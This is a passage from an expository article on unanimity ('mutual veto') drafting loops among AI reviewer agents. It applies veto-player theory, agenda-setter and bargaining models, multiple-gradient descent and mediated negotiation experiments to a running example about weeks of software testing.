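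A designer of a drafting loop has an advantage over these researchers, because the designer knows which agents have a veto and can have each agent rank a set of alternatives before the loop begins. The designer can then calculate the acceptance set and compare it with the agents' behavior, which may differ. Ganghof notes that an opposition party may reject a small improvement because helping the government would lose it votes. He measures this with a sacrifice ratio, which is the greatest distance from its ideal that a player will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal and the existing policy. A truthful reviewer has a ratio of 1. If C has a ratio of 0.6, then from a draft of 16 weeks it accepts only numbers within 1.2 weeks of its ideal, and the possible results shrink from 12–14 to 12.8–14. A language model instructed to accept only clear improvements might behave similarly.

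### The lowest common denominator

Mutual veto can lead to an agreement that goes only as far as the least willing party wants, but it doesn't have to. Critics often say that unanimity produces this result, which they call the lowest common denominator. From a draft of 16 weeks, all three reviewers want less testing, and C wants the smallest cut, to 14 weeks. The lowest common denominator is therefore 14, but C would still accept 12. Where the reviewers end up between 12 and 14 depends on who makes the proposals.

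How far C will go depends on the default, which is what happens if the reviewers fail to agree. Suppose the default is 24 weeks of testing instead of 16, and C compares each proposal with that. C would then accept as little as 4 weeks, so a bad default can make even the least willing reviewer accept a large change. Tsebelis says that his theory is, strictly speaking, about the default, but he treats the default as the same as existing policy because the two usually coincide in parliaments.

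In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf made the most influential case against unanimity in an ongoing organisation. He compared the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, with programmes that the West German federal government ran jointly with the states. In both, central decisions needed unanimous or nearly unanimous agreement from the member governments.

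Scharpf accepts the usual argument for unanimity in one-off decisions. If governments remain free to act alone when they fail to agree, they will join a common policy only if they expect to gain from it. But once the policy exists, it continues if they fail to agree. As circumstances change, the policy may start to work badly even by its original standards, but it survives as long as one member still prefers it. The members may also have given up the power to deal with the problem on their own.

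To see the trap in the testing example, suppose the panel adopts 10 weeks as a standing rule. Better testing tools then lower the ideal points from 4, 8 and 14 weeks to 2, 3 and 10. The rule is now C's ideal, so C vetoes every change, while A and B are 8 and 7 weeks from their ideals. The rule is still Pareto optimal, so the stopping theorem still holds, but the rule suits the panel as a whole less well than before. If C's ideal had fallen to 7 instead, all three would have agreed to shorten the tests.

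Scharpf's main example is the Common Agricultural Policy, which guaranteed farmers high prices. This led to large surpluses, which Europeans paid for through higher food prices and through taxes spent on buying and storing the excess. The governments made only modest adjustments in 1984, after the default of keeping the policy unchanged had become worse for them because Britain had threatened to leave and the policy was close to bankruptcy.

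Scharpf argues that the trap arises only when unanimity is combined with bargaining, in which each member pursues its own interest. In problem-solving, by contrast, members share a goal and will accept some individual losses to reach it. A panel in which one agent speaks for speed, one for cost and one for safety will bargain, because each agent's instructions give it a separate interest to defend.

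Scharpf later narrowed the argument. In *What have we learned* (2001), he acknowledges a growing number of case studies in which European regulations gave more protection than the lowest common denominator would have. He returned to the subject in *The Joint-Decision Trap Revisited* (2006). He has continued to defend the basic model where its conditions hold, but accepts that they don't hold everywhere and that, even where they do, the outcome isn't always blockage or a minimal compromise.

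The charge is most accurate when reviewers are deciding a single issue, the least willing reviewer finds the default acceptable, and nobody can offer that reviewer anything in return for agreeing.

A famous example of gridlock, the liberum veto of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, was more extreme than mutual veto. It allowed a single deputy to end a session of the parliament, the Sejm, and cancel everything the deputies had already agreed. Deputies used it from 1652 onwards, and in the thirty years after 1733, under King Augustus III, only one session passed any laws. Historians caution against blaming the rule alone. The Sejm had worked by consensus for generations before 1652, and in later years powerful nobles and foreign governments paid deputies to use the veto. Deputies could also get around the veto by forming a confederation, which decided by majority.

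### Package deals

Reviewers can change a frozen draft by trading one issue for another. Suppose the panel must also decide how many weeks engineers will closely monitor the tool after release. A would choose 0 weeks, B 4 and C 10. B and C each care as much about a week of monitoring as a week of testing. A cares a quarter as much about a week of monitoring, because monitoring doesn't delay the release.

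The draft has 10 weeks of testing and 2 of monitoring. No amendment that changes only one of these numbers can pass, since A wants less of both and C wants more of both. A proposer then offers 8 weeks of testing together with 6 of monitoring. The table gives each reviewer's total distance from its ideals, with A's distance on monitoring weighted at one quarter.

| Reviewer | Draft (10 and 2) | Package (8 and 6) |
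|---|---|---|
| A | 6 + 0.5 = 6.5 | 4 + 1.5 = 5.5 |
| B | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| C | 4 + 8 = 12 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

Everyone gains, so the package passes. This is possible because A and C have different priorities. If A cared about monitoring as much as testing, the package would raise A's total from 8 to 10, and A would veto it. No other package within the range of their disagreement would help either, because anything A gained C would lose. Ganghof points out that Tsebelis rules out such trades by assuming that players weigh all issues equally and make no side payments. Without these assumptions, even many veto players could easily agree on change if they had different priorities.

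A second issue can make a draft less likely to be frozen, even when the reviewers weigh both issues equally. If three ideal points and a draft fall at random on a line, the draft is frozen half the time. If they fall at random in a square, where each dimension is one issue and reviewers judge by straight-line distance, the draft is frozen only when it lies inside the triangle formed by the ideal points, which happens about 8 percent of the time.

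Reviewers that work together repeatedly can also trade over time, with one giving way today because others will give way later. *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* models such repeated dealings and finds that policy can respond better to shocks when there are more veto players, because each has less incentive to break off cooperation. This challenges the usual view that more veto players make policy harder to adapt. It doesn't refute Tsebelis's geometric argument, which assumes that nobody accepts a loss today for a later reward. He excludes such trades on purpose, because allowing them could make almost any outcome acceptable.

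Trades have drawbacks. Scharpf describes endless haggling in the European Community, where members used their vetoes on matters of substance to get a better share of the money. In West Germany, the states avoided this with simple rules. Each state received federal funds according to a formula, such as its number of inhabitants or registered cars. If equal treatment proved impossible, no state was to receive less than before. This second rule makes every existing benefit a minimum for the next agreement.

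Scharpf also identifies situations in which compensation doesn't work. Some losses, such as a government's loss of autonomy, have no price. Sometimes the costs of a proposal are certain while its benefits are vague and may never arrive. And when a group as a whole is losing, its members may be too busy avoiding their own share of the loss to notice that they could reduce the total. A safety reviewer could easily face the first two problems. It may be unable to say how many weeks of monitoring would make up for a small added risk of catastrophic failure, and it will then veto the package along with everything else.

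## How the order of proposals shapes the result

If the draft starts at 16 weeks, the testing panel ends up between 12 and 14, and whoever proposes first can decide where. A and B, whose ideals are 4 and 8 weeks, would both offer 12, the lowest number that C accepts. C would offer its ideal of 14. Either offer passes if the reviewers judge truthfully, and both are Pareto optimal, so later proposers can't undo them.

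Order matters even when proposers don't plan ahead. Suppose one reviewer suggests 12.5 weeks and another suggests 15. If 12.5 comes up first, everybody accepts it, and A and B then veto 15. If 15 comes up first, everybody accepts it, but C then vetoes 12.5, because 15 is 1 week from C's ideal and 12.5 is 1.5 weeks from it. The panel can still improve on 15 but can no longer get below 13.

### The agenda setter

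In economics, an agenda setter is someone who controls which proposals come to a vote. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models an official, such as a school superintendent, who proposes a budget to voters. The official wants the largest budget possible and knows what the voters want. The voters decide in a single majority vote, and if they reject the proposal, the budget reverts to a level fixed by law.

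Suppose the median voter wants a budget of 10 million dollars, and every voter prefers budgets closer to their own ideal. If rejection means a budget of 8 million, the official can get 12 million approved. A worse fallback lets the official get a larger budget, 16 million if rejection means 4 million and 20 million if it means no budget at all. Romer and Rosenthal conclude that most voters may be better off if the official can levy some tax without their approval, because the official can then no longer threaten them with having no schools.

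They suggested Oregon as a place to test the model. School districts there could spend a certain amount without a vote, set by law at their 1916 spending plus 6 percent a year. This fallback amount therefore varied widely between districts for reasons unrelated to their current spending.

Under mutual veto, the proposer has to satisfy the least willing reviewer instead of the median voter. If the current draft is q weeks and q is above 14, that reviewer is C, which accepts any proposal down to 28 − q weeks. The table shows the result when each reviewer goes first.

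| First draft | A proposes first | B proposes first | C proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 15 | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| 16 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 20 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| 24 | 4 | 8 | 14 |

Proposing first gives no advantage when the draft is already Pareto optimal, and the advantage grows as the draft gets worse. A neutral mediator who makes all the proposals has the same power. If the draft is 24 weeks, the mediator can propose any number between 4 and 14, and the panel will accept it and be unable to change it afterwards.

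### Small steps and far-sighted vetoes

A limit on the size of amendments removes the first proposer's advantage. If each amendment can change the draft by at most one week, the panel moves from 16 weeks to 15 and then stops at 14, whoever proposes. However, the limit gives the whole advantage to the reviewer whose ideal is closest to the draft. If the first draft were 1 week, the panel would stop at 4 under the same limit, which is A's ideal.

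These results assume that reviewers compare each amendment only with the current draft. A far-sighted reviewer also considers how the amendment will affect later rounds. Suppose amendments have no size limit, the draft is 16, C offers 15, and A has the next turn. If A accepts, C will refuse anything below 13. If A vetoes, the draft stays at 16 and A can offer 12. A therefore does better by vetoing an amendment that it prefers to the draft. The veto helps A only because A can make a large proposal later. If the one-week limit applies to everyone, A gains nothing from waiting, since C will always stop the draft at 14.

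Diermeier and Fong (2010), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, found a similar refusal under majority rule. In their example, three players divide ten dollars in whole dollars, and one of them, the setter, makes all the proposals. The existing division is 3 for the setter, 3 for player 2 and 4 for player 3. If the setter can propose only once, it proposes 7, 3 and 0. Player 2 loses nothing and votes yes, which is enough for a majority.

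Suppose the setter will almost certainly be able to propose again. Once player 3 has nothing, the setter can propose to keep all ten dollars, and player 3 will accept because it has nothing to lose. Player 2 foresees this and rejects the first offer, even though that offer costs player 2 nothing immediately. The setter ends up with only 4 dollars and the others with 3 each, so the setter would have done better without the right to propose again. Under mutual veto, player 3 could have blocked the first offer on its own, but player 2 refuses for much the same reason as A, because accepting would weaken its position in the next round.

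### Chen and Ordeshook's veto game

The veto game of Chen and Ordeshook is the closest known formal model of a drafting loop with far-sighted reviewers. Its players live with the policy in force during every round, so if they veto a replacement for a bad policy, they live with the bad one for longer. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 measures their patience. A player with δ = 0.9 cares 90 percent as much about the next round as about the current one.

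When deciding whether to veto, a player compares the offer with its continuation value, which is what it can expect from the rest of the game if it refuses. Suppose the current policy is q, the player's own turn comes in k rounds, and it will then propose y, which everyone will accept for good. Expressed as an average per round, the continuation value is the right-hand side of this condition for accepting an offer x:

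u(x) ≥ (1 − δᵏ) · u(q) + δᵏ · u(y).

The player gets q for k rounds and y from then on. In the equilibrium that Chen and Ordeshook describe, the proposer works out these values for all the other players, offers them just enough to accept, and keeps the rest of the gain. Nobody uses a veto, but the threat of one determines what the proposer offers.

Under a fixed order, players who propose early have an advantage. A player who waits longer for its turn has to put up with a bad status quo for longer, so it settles for less. Applying the same reasoning to the testing panel, where 16 weeks stays in force until the reviewers agree and turns rotate from A to B to C, gives the following results.

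| Discount factor δ | A proposes first | B proposes first | C proposes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 13 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 13.20 | 13.33 | 13.48 |
| 0.99 | 13.32 | 13.33 | 13.35 |

In the top row, reviewers care only about the present round, so the results match those for truthful reviewers. In the lower rows, C no longer accepts 12, because it can wait for its own turn. A gets a lower number than B, although both want a low number, because C must wait two rounds for its turn after A's offer and only one after B's. The order matters far less when reviewers are patient. The choice of first proposer shifts the result by two weeks when nobody looks ahead, but by little more than a quarter of a week when δ is 0.9.

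Chen and Ordeshook also consider drawing the proposer at random in each round, which they regard as fairer because it removes the bias from the order. On the testing panel with δ = 0.9, the result is 13.2 weeks if A or B is drawn first and 13.6 weeks if C is. A and B now do equally well, since neither has a better place in the order. But the reviewer drawn first still gains from going first, so the procedure is fair only before the outcome of the draw is known.

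The equilibrium requires each player to know the others' ideal points and how patient they are, to expect everyone to follow the same strategy in every round, and to believe that an agreement will last. The designer of a panel of AI agents could meet the first requirement by giving every agent the others' instructions, but agents that can hide their preferences may veto as a bluff. The belief that an agreement will last is reasonable if the agreed policy is Pareto optimal, since any such policy can persist in the model.

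Agreements to take turns are harder to sustain, because each player may want to stop when its favourite policy is in force. Chen and Ordeshook show that players can keep to the rotation if vetoing the next step triggers a default that is worse for everyone.

Anesi and Seidmann (2012), in *Bargaining in Standing Committees*, went further than Chen and Ordeshook on a narrower problem, in which players divide a fixed resource and a randomly chosen player makes the proposal in each round. Under unanimity, every equilibrium of the type they study gives the same payoffs, and the players agree at once without wasting any of the resource. For example, if three players with the same discount factor, δ = 0.9, divide 100 hours of computing time and have nothing until they agree, the first proposer gets 40 hours and the others get 30 each. If the players cared only about the present round, the first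 proposer would get all 100. Under voting rules that require less than unanimity, patient players can get stuck with a division that wastes most of the resource.

Unanimity causes a different loss when some players are more patient than others. An impatient player would like more hours now and fewer later, and a patient one would accept that trade. But the impatient player can later veto the cut to its share. The patient player foresees this and doesn't agree to the trade, although both would have gained from it.

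Agreement may come more slowly in practice. *Veto power in committees* (2010) reports that laboratory committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than committees without one. This is only indirect evidence about mutual veto, because there everyone has the same power to block.

### When waiting costs nothing

In many drafting loops, the draft takes effect only after the discussion ends, as may be the case with a release plan. *Bargaining over an endogenous agenda* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2014) models this case with almost the same stopping rule as the drafting loop. Proposers take turns trying to amend the draft. An accepted amendment starts a new round, and the process ends when every proposer in a round has either passed or failed to get an amendment accepted. Players care only about the final policy, not how long it takes to reach it.

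The model covers voting rules from majority to unanimity, and proposers need not have a vote. Anesi and Seidmann had in mind bodies such as the European Union's Council of Ministers. The Council makes more than 80 percent of its decisions without a final vote, and it considers proposals from the European Commission, which has no vote there.

In one example, two players divide a pie, both must agree, and each gets one chance to propose. The player who proposes second gets everything. If the first offer fails, the second player can offer to keep the whole pie, and the first player accepts because refusing would also leave it with nothing. The second player therefore vetoes any first offer that gives it less than the whole pie.

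The testing panel works the same way. If the order is A, B, C and the draft is still 16 when C's turn comes, C will offer 14, and the others will accept because the alternative is 16. Knowing this, C vetoes 12 when A offers it. If C goes first and B last, the result is 12, because B can make the final offer and C can't credibly refuse it. The last proposer now has the power that the first proposer had when reviewers judged truthfully.

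| How reviewers judge amendments | Order A, B, C | Order C, A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Against the current draft only | 12 | 14 |
| Looking ahead, with δ = 0.9 and the old draft in force | 13.20 | 13.48 |
| Looking ahead, with no cost of waiting | 14 | 12 |

A designer who wants to limit one agent's influence can't simply put it last, since that might give it the most power. The right order depends on whether the agents look ahead and whether delay leaves them worse off. It isn't obvious which row best describes language models, and it may depend on their instructions. An agent told to compare two texts will probably behave as the top row describes, while an agent told to get the best final text for its side has a reason to plan ahead.

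Anesi and Seidmann also ask what happens when a chair can choose the order. Only the order for the first draft matters, because in equilibrium the players can get from that draft to the final policy in one amendment. If no player is indifferent between any two policies and the model's set of lasting policies is unique, a chair who also makes proposals can do no better than to go last. If some players are indifferent, the chair may prefer to go second to last. The result is less useful for prose, because a reviewer is often indifferent between two wordings.

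When voters look ahead, requiring more votes can also make a policy easier to replace. In another of their examples, six voters choose among policies w, x, y and z. If four votes are enough, w beats x, but z beats w. Policy x can survive because moving to w would lead to z, which too few voters prefer to x. If the rule requires five votes, z no longer beats w, so voters can replace x with w without ending up at z. If the rule requires unanimity, none of the four policies can be replaced, because every change would hurt someone.

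### What an agenda can do under majority rule

Mutual veto limits what a proposer can achieve by arranging a series of votes. Under majority rule, there may be almost no limit. Suppose three agents are dividing 100 hours of computing time and currently have 34, 33 and 33. The first agent proposes 50, 50 and 0, which the first two prefer. It then proposes 98, 1 and 1, which gives both the first and third agents more than they had. Two majority votes have taken the group from a nearly equal division to one that gives the first agent almost everything. Under mutual veto, the third agent would have blocked the first proposal.

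The McKelvey–Schofield theorem generalises this problem. Richard McKelvey proved a version in 1976 for voters who judge policies by their distance from an ideal point, and Norman Schofield extended it in 1978 to a wider class of preferences. When a decision involves two or more dimensions, usually no policy beats every other in a majority vote. A series of majority votes can then lead from any policy to any other if voters choose the option they prefer each time, so whoever sets the agenda can choose where the series ends.

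The theorem doesn't apply when the choice is a single number, such as the length of testing. Majority rule then leads to the median ideal of 8 weeks, which beats every alternative. The theorem also doesn't show that real committees move aimlessly from one policy to another. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule* (1978) compared several theories with the choices of laboratory committees whose members had fairly fixed preferences. The majority-rule equilibrium, a policy that no majority wants to replace, was consistently the best predictor of their choices.

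Voters who look ahead can't always stop an agenda setter from getting the outcome it wants. Player 2 stopped the setter in Diermeier and Fong's example, but Diermeier and Fong say that their main results depend on the dollars being indivisible. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied a setter who makes a series of proposals to far-sighted voters and can't commit to future ones. They found that, when the range of possible policies is rich enough, the setter gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default.

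An agenda setter has no such power over truthful reviewers with a mutual veto, because even a long series of amendments can't move the draft outside the acceptance set of the first draft. If A made every proposal on the testing panel, it could bring a draft of 16 weeks down to 12, but never to A's ideal of 4.

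## Small amendments and local traps

The stopping theorem assumes that proposers can offer any alternative to the draft. Agents that edit a text usually change one sentence or clause at a time. The loop can then stop at a draft even though every reviewer would prefer a very different one, because the small changes needed to get there pass through worse drafts. This didn't happen on the testing panel, where every one-week step from 16 weeks to 14 suited all three reviewers.

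### A trap without disagreement

Suppose several reviewers have identical preferences and a single number x describes the draft. It might measure how much of a process is automated, where a mostly manual process and a mostly automatic one both work, but a mixture causes confusion. Every reviewer has the utility

u(x) = −(x² − 1)² + 0.3x.

This function has two peaks. The lower one is at x = −0.96, with a utility of −0.29, and the higher one is at x = 1.04, with a utility of 0.31. Between them, the utility falls to −1.01 at x = −0.08.

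If the first draft is −0.5 and each amendment can change x by at most 0.1, the loop moves to the lower peak and stops near −0.96. All the reviewers would prefer 1.04, but they veto every small step towards it because each one makes the draft worse. The only other drafts they would accept in place of −0.96 lie between 0.56 and 1.36, so a single amendment would have to change x by at least about 1.5 to reach one.

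A majority vote, or one reviewer editing alone, would get stuck at the same point, because nobody disagrees. The vetoes therefore don't cause the problem. Larger amendments would solve it. A proposer that picked x at random between −2 and 2 would land in the acceptable range about once in five tries. A different first draft would also help, since small steps lead to the higher peak from any starting point above −0.08.

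### Pareto stationarity

A draft is Pareto stationary if no small change benefits all reviewers to first order, that is, judging only by the slopes of their utilities at that draft. If the draft consists of several numbers, a reviewer has one slope for each number, and the list of these slopes is its gradient. Let gᵢ be the gradient of reviewer i and d a small change to the draft. The reviewer gains if gᵢ · d is positive, where gᵢ · d is the sum of each slope times the change in the corresponding number.

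Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal*, give an equivalent definition. A draft is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the gradients is zero:

λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λₙgₙ = 0,

where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1. The convex hull of the gradients is the set of all such averages, so the condition is that zero lies in the convex hull. If it does, the reviewers' gains from any small change, weighted in the same way, also add up to zero, and therefore they can't all be positive. If it doesn't, the point of the hull nearest to zero gives a direction that benefits everyone, as *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) proves.

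On the testing panel, a draft of 10 weeks gives slopes of −1 for A and B, who want fewer weeks, and +1 for C. With weights of one quarter each for A and B and one half for C, the weighted average is zero, so the draft is Pareto stationary. At 16 weeks all three slopes are −1, so no weighted average of them is zero and the draft is not Pareto stationary.

If the utilities are smooth, every Pareto optimal draft is Pareto stationary. Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) state a partial converse in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*. If every reviewer's loss (their utility with the sign reversed) is convex, a Pareto stationary draft is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning no alternative is better for all reviewers at once. A loss is convex if a draft halfway between two others never has a higher loss than the average of their losses.

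When the reviewers' losses are convex, no alternative to a Pareto stationary draft is better for everyone. At such a draft, the sum of the losses, weighted by λ, has zero slope, and a convex function is at its minimum wherever its slope is zero. An alternative that was better for everyone would have a lower weighted sum, so none can exist. Full Pareto optimality needs a stronger condition, such as strictly convex losses, because a reviewer with zero weight may still be able to gain without harming the others.

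Without convexity, a Pareto stationary draft can be poor. Both peaks in the example with identical reviewers are Pareto stationary, and so is the bottom of the valley between them, because the slope there is also zero. Reviewers who compare two texts would leave the bottom at once, since a small step either way is an improvement, but a test based only on slopes would stop there.

*Accelerating Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimisation via Predictive-Gradient Catalysts* (2026) maps such traps for two objectives that partly conflict. Treat them as the losses of two reviewers, P and Q, for a draft with two numbers, x and y:

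P's loss = (x² − 1)² + 2y²

Q's loss = (x + 0.5)² + (y − 2)².

At (1, 0), P's loss is 0 and Q's is 6.25. At (−1, 0), P's loss is also 0 and Q's is 4.25, so an amendment from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) would pass. But P vetoes every small move away from (1, 0), because each one would raise its loss above zero.

### Multiple-gradient descent

Mutual veto has a numerical counterpart that engineers use to train one model on several tasks at once. Désidéri's 2012 paper *Multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) for multiobjective optimization* proposed a method that changes the design only in directions that improve every objective. Related methods go back at least to 1980. One round goes as follows, in terms of reviewers and utilities.

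1. Compute every reviewer's gradient at the current draft.
2. Find the weighted average of the gradients that is closest to zero.
3. If this average is zero, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the draft a small step in the direction of the average.

*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) explains that this direction maximizes the smallest gain among the reviewers, minus a penalty on the size of the step. The stopping measure is γ, the length of the average. It is zero exactly when the draft is Pareto stationary, and otherwise every reviewer gains at a rate of at least γ².

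The algorithm finds an improvement to the earlier package deal, where the draft had 10 weeks of testing and 2 of monitoring. The gradients, with testing first, are (−1, −0.25) for A, (−1, 1) for B and (1, 1) for C. The weighted average closest to zero has a length of 0.32 and points towards 1.6 more weeks of monitoring for each week less of testing. This swap gains A and C 0.6 each and B 2.6. The draft therefore wasn't Pareto stationary, since a small change to both numbers benefited all three agents even though every amendment to a single number had failed.

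With small steps, the algorithm continues to 8.75 weeks of testing and 4 of monitoring, where it stops because no change benefits both B and C. Reviewers with a mutual veto would also accept a further cut of 0.75 weeks of testing in exchange for 0.75 more weeks of monitoring. B and C would be as well off as before, and A would gain 0.56. Multiple-gradient descent therefore resembles a panel of cautious reviewers, who veto any change that doesn't benefit them. If even one reviewer is indifferent to every small change, its gradient is zero and the algorithm stops.

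Hu and colleagues prove a more general result for smooth, nonnegative losses. A method approaches Pareto stationarity if each step follows a weighted average of the gradients, doesn't conflict with any objective and has a suitable size. The smallest γ found in T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller may take a hundred times as many steps. Their result is close to a convergence proof for mutual veto with small amendments, but an agent that proposes edits by trial and error doesn't follow the gradients.

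Varam and AlHajri use a test problem whose main objective has two low points, only one of which is also best for a secondary objective. Multiple-gradient descent and four other standard methods stopped in the wrong place from all three starting points. The method that reached the better point treats the objectives unequally, following the main one as closely as it can while guaranteeing some progress on the secondary one. It may let the main objective get worse on the way, and a reviewer with a veto would block such a step.

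### Clauses that depend on one another

A small amendment to a contract or policy changes few of its clauses. Suppose a policy defines "incident" narrowly and requires a report within a day. All reviewers rate it 5, and they would rate a broad definition with a one-week deadline 8. They would rate a broad definition with a one-day deadline only 3, because it would swamp the staff. They would rate a narrow definition with a one-week deadline 2, because it would delay urgent reports. Either change alone lowers the rating, so a loop that changes one clause at a time stops at the original policy.

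Verel, Liefooghe and colleagues (2012), in *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives*, counted the drafts at which this kind of loop can stop. Their artificial drafts had 18 yes-or-no clauses, giving 262,144 possible drafts. Starting from a random draft, their search repeatedly changed one clause in a way that harmed no objective and improved at least one. If each objective stands for a reviewer, this is mutual veto with one-clause amendments.

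When two objectives largely agreed (a correlation of 0.9) and the value of each clause depended on four others, an average of 672 drafts were stopping points. When the objectives largely conflicted (a correlation of −0.9), the average was 82,093, almost a third of all drafts. More interdependence also added stopping points. When the objectives largely agreed, the number rose from 192 to 6,048 as the number of others that each clause depended on rose from two to ten. With five conflicting objectives, almost every draft was a stopping point. Some of these drafts were Pareto optimal, so not all of them were traps. But a larger panel with opposed interests will probably stop close to where it starts.

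### Strict and tolerant voters

*Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known experiment on a loop of this kind. Two computer agents negotiated a contract of 100 clauses, each either present or absent, so there were about 10³⁰ possible contracts. Each agent had a random value between −1 and 1 for every pair of clauses, and its utility for a contract was the sum of the values for all pairs in which both clauses were present.

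A mediator began with a random contract. As in the drafting loop, it proposed one change at a time to the last version both agents had accepted. Each change added or removed one clause, and the process ended after a fixed number of proposals. Strict agents, which Klein and colleagues call hill-climbers, accepted a change only if it raised their own utility.

With two strict agents and interdependent clauses, the final contract reached on average 87 percent of the best possible total utility. When the clauses were independent, the average was 98 percent. In a typical run with interdependent clauses, the mediator found only two changes that both agents accepted.

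Interdependence probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If each agent valued each independent clause at a random number between −1 and 1, the agents would disagree on about half the clauses, and vetoes would freeze all of those. The final contract would reach only 75 percent of the best total, or 88 percent on a scale from the worst contract to the best. A result of 98 percent suggests that the agents' preferences conflicted less when the clauses were independent.

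A cleaner comparison keeps the interdependent contracts and changes the voters. Tolerant agents, or annealers, sometimes accept a loss. The name comes from simulated annealing, a search method that takes some steps downhill early on so that it can cross valleys. If a change would cost the agent an amount L, the agent accepts it with probability

P = min(1, e^(−L/T)).

The paper prints "max" instead of "min", which must be a mistake, since "max" would make the agents accept every proposal. T is a "temperature" that falls during the negotiation. An agent has a 61 percent chance of accepting a loss of 5 when T is 10, but less than a 1 percent chance when T is 1, so by the end it behaves like a strict agent.

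The table shows total utility as a share of the best possible total, and each agent's utility as a share of its own best.

| Agents | Total | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Agent 1 strict, agent 2 tolerant | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Both tolerant | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Both agents do better if both are tolerant than if both are strict, but each does better by being strict, whatever the other does. Against a strict opponent, a strict agent earns about 0.73 instead of 0.51, and against a tolerant one it earns 0.99 instead of 0.84. This is a prisoner's dilemma, where individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

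An agent could start out tolerant and become strict if its opponent proves strict. However, telling the two types apart takes several hundred proposals, and the agents settle 40 to 60 percent of the final total in the first 100. Starting at a low temperature removes the penalty for tolerance, but the total is then only slightly better than with two strict agents.

Tolerance also helps on a more realistic problem. Marsa-Maestre, Gimenez-Guzman and colleagues (2019), in *Nonlinear negotiation approaches for complex-network optimization*, simulated Wi-Fi networks in which two internet providers each controlled half of the access points. The same kind of mediator proposed changing one radio channel at a time. On the smallest networks, strict and tolerant providers reached the same total utility, 15.9. On the largest, with about 100 randomly placed access points and 500 devices, strict providers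 reached 188 and tolerant ones 208. Strict providers here accepted changes that left them no worse off, which is closer to the drafting loop than the hill-climbers' rule is.

### A mediator that pursues rejected drafts

Klein and colleagues avoid the dilemma by moving the tolerance from the agents to the mediator. The agents can stay strict, but the mediator sometimes continues from a contract that one or both of them rejected, because further changes to it may lead to a better one. It does this less often as the negotiation goes on.

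Mediated contract negotiation worked poorly when the two agents could vote only yes or no on each proposed change. In the improved version, they also mark each vote as strong or weak. A strong acceptance counts 1, a weak acceptance 0, a weak rejection −1 and a strong rejection −2. The mediator adopts a change if the two votes add up to at least zero, and occasionally adopts one with a negative score. The final contracts reached about 99 percent of the highest possible combined value for the two agents.

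A strong acceptance can therefore override a weak rejection, so a single refusal no longer stops an amendment. This also gives agents a reason to exaggerate, because an agent that marks every vote as strong can push through changes that benefit it slightly and block those that benefit the other. The table gives the utilities of agents 1 and 2, in that order.

| Votes | Annealing mediator | With a limit on overrides |
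|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 0.84 and 0.84 | 0.84 and 0.84 |
| Agent 1 exaggerates, agent 2 is truthful | 0.93 and 0.66 | 0.78 and 0.81 |
| Both exaggerate | 0.81 and 0.81 | 0.79 and 0.79 |

Under the plain annealing mediator, an agent gains by exaggerating no matter what the other agent does, but the total falls to 0.92 if both exaggerate. Rationing strong votes didn't help, because an exaggerator could save them for the end. Preventing either agent from ever being more than three overrides ahead of the other did work.

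With this limit, an agent does better by being truthful whatever the other agent does, because it uses almost all its overrides on changes that matter to it, while an exaggerator wastes many on small gains. Truthful agents still reached 98 percent of the best total. The experiments covered several patterns of exaggeration but don't rule out cleverer strategies, which the general theory of strategic vetoes covers.

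Tolerant agents also took longer to settle, needing about 800 proposals, while strict agents typically needed about 100. All of these results are for two agents and clauses that interact in pairs. Klein and colleagues expect interactions among three or more clauses to make the search harder.

### Splitting the draft into parts

Another approach is to find groups of clauses that can be settled separately. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (Robu and Klein, 2025) represents each yes-or-no issue as a point and connects two points if the value of one issue depends on the other. A program then looks for a few issues whose removal would break the network into separate clusters. The mediator tries every combination of settings for these connecting issues and, for each combination, finds the best settings within each cluster. It then compares the totals across combinations.

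With eight issues, checking every package takes 2⁸ = 256 evaluations. If one issue connects a cluster of four to a cluster of three, the mediator needs only 2 × (2⁴ + 2³) = 48. Robu and Klein estimate that splitting 100 issues into five clusters of 20, with six connecting issues, reduces the evaluations from about 10³⁰ to 336 million.

How much splitting helps depends on how the issues are connected. In tests with 50 issues and 50 connections, the mediator needed about 61,000 questions when a few issues had most of the connections, but 807,000 when the connections were random. If almost every issue depends on almost every other, splitting hardly helps.

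The mediator in this version looks for the greatest total utility, and the deal includes a payment that can compensate the losers. Without a payment, a reviewer may veto the package with the greatest total. Settling each cluster separately can also prevent trades between clusters, such as less testing in exchange for more monitoring. Robu and Klein's other version avoids this by keeping all the Pareto optimal options for each cluster until the end. It asks the agents only which of two contracts they prefer, but it needs 4 to 5.5 times as many questions.

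### Compromises written by language models

A language model can rewrite several clauses at once, whereas random amendments change one at a time. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) tested this in simulations where agents had to agree on a sentence of at most 15 words about global warming. In each round, GPT-3.5 wrote ten sentences combining two groups' positions. A program turned the meaning of each sentence into a list of numbers, and the mediator proposed the sentence whose numbers were closest to the average for the two positions.

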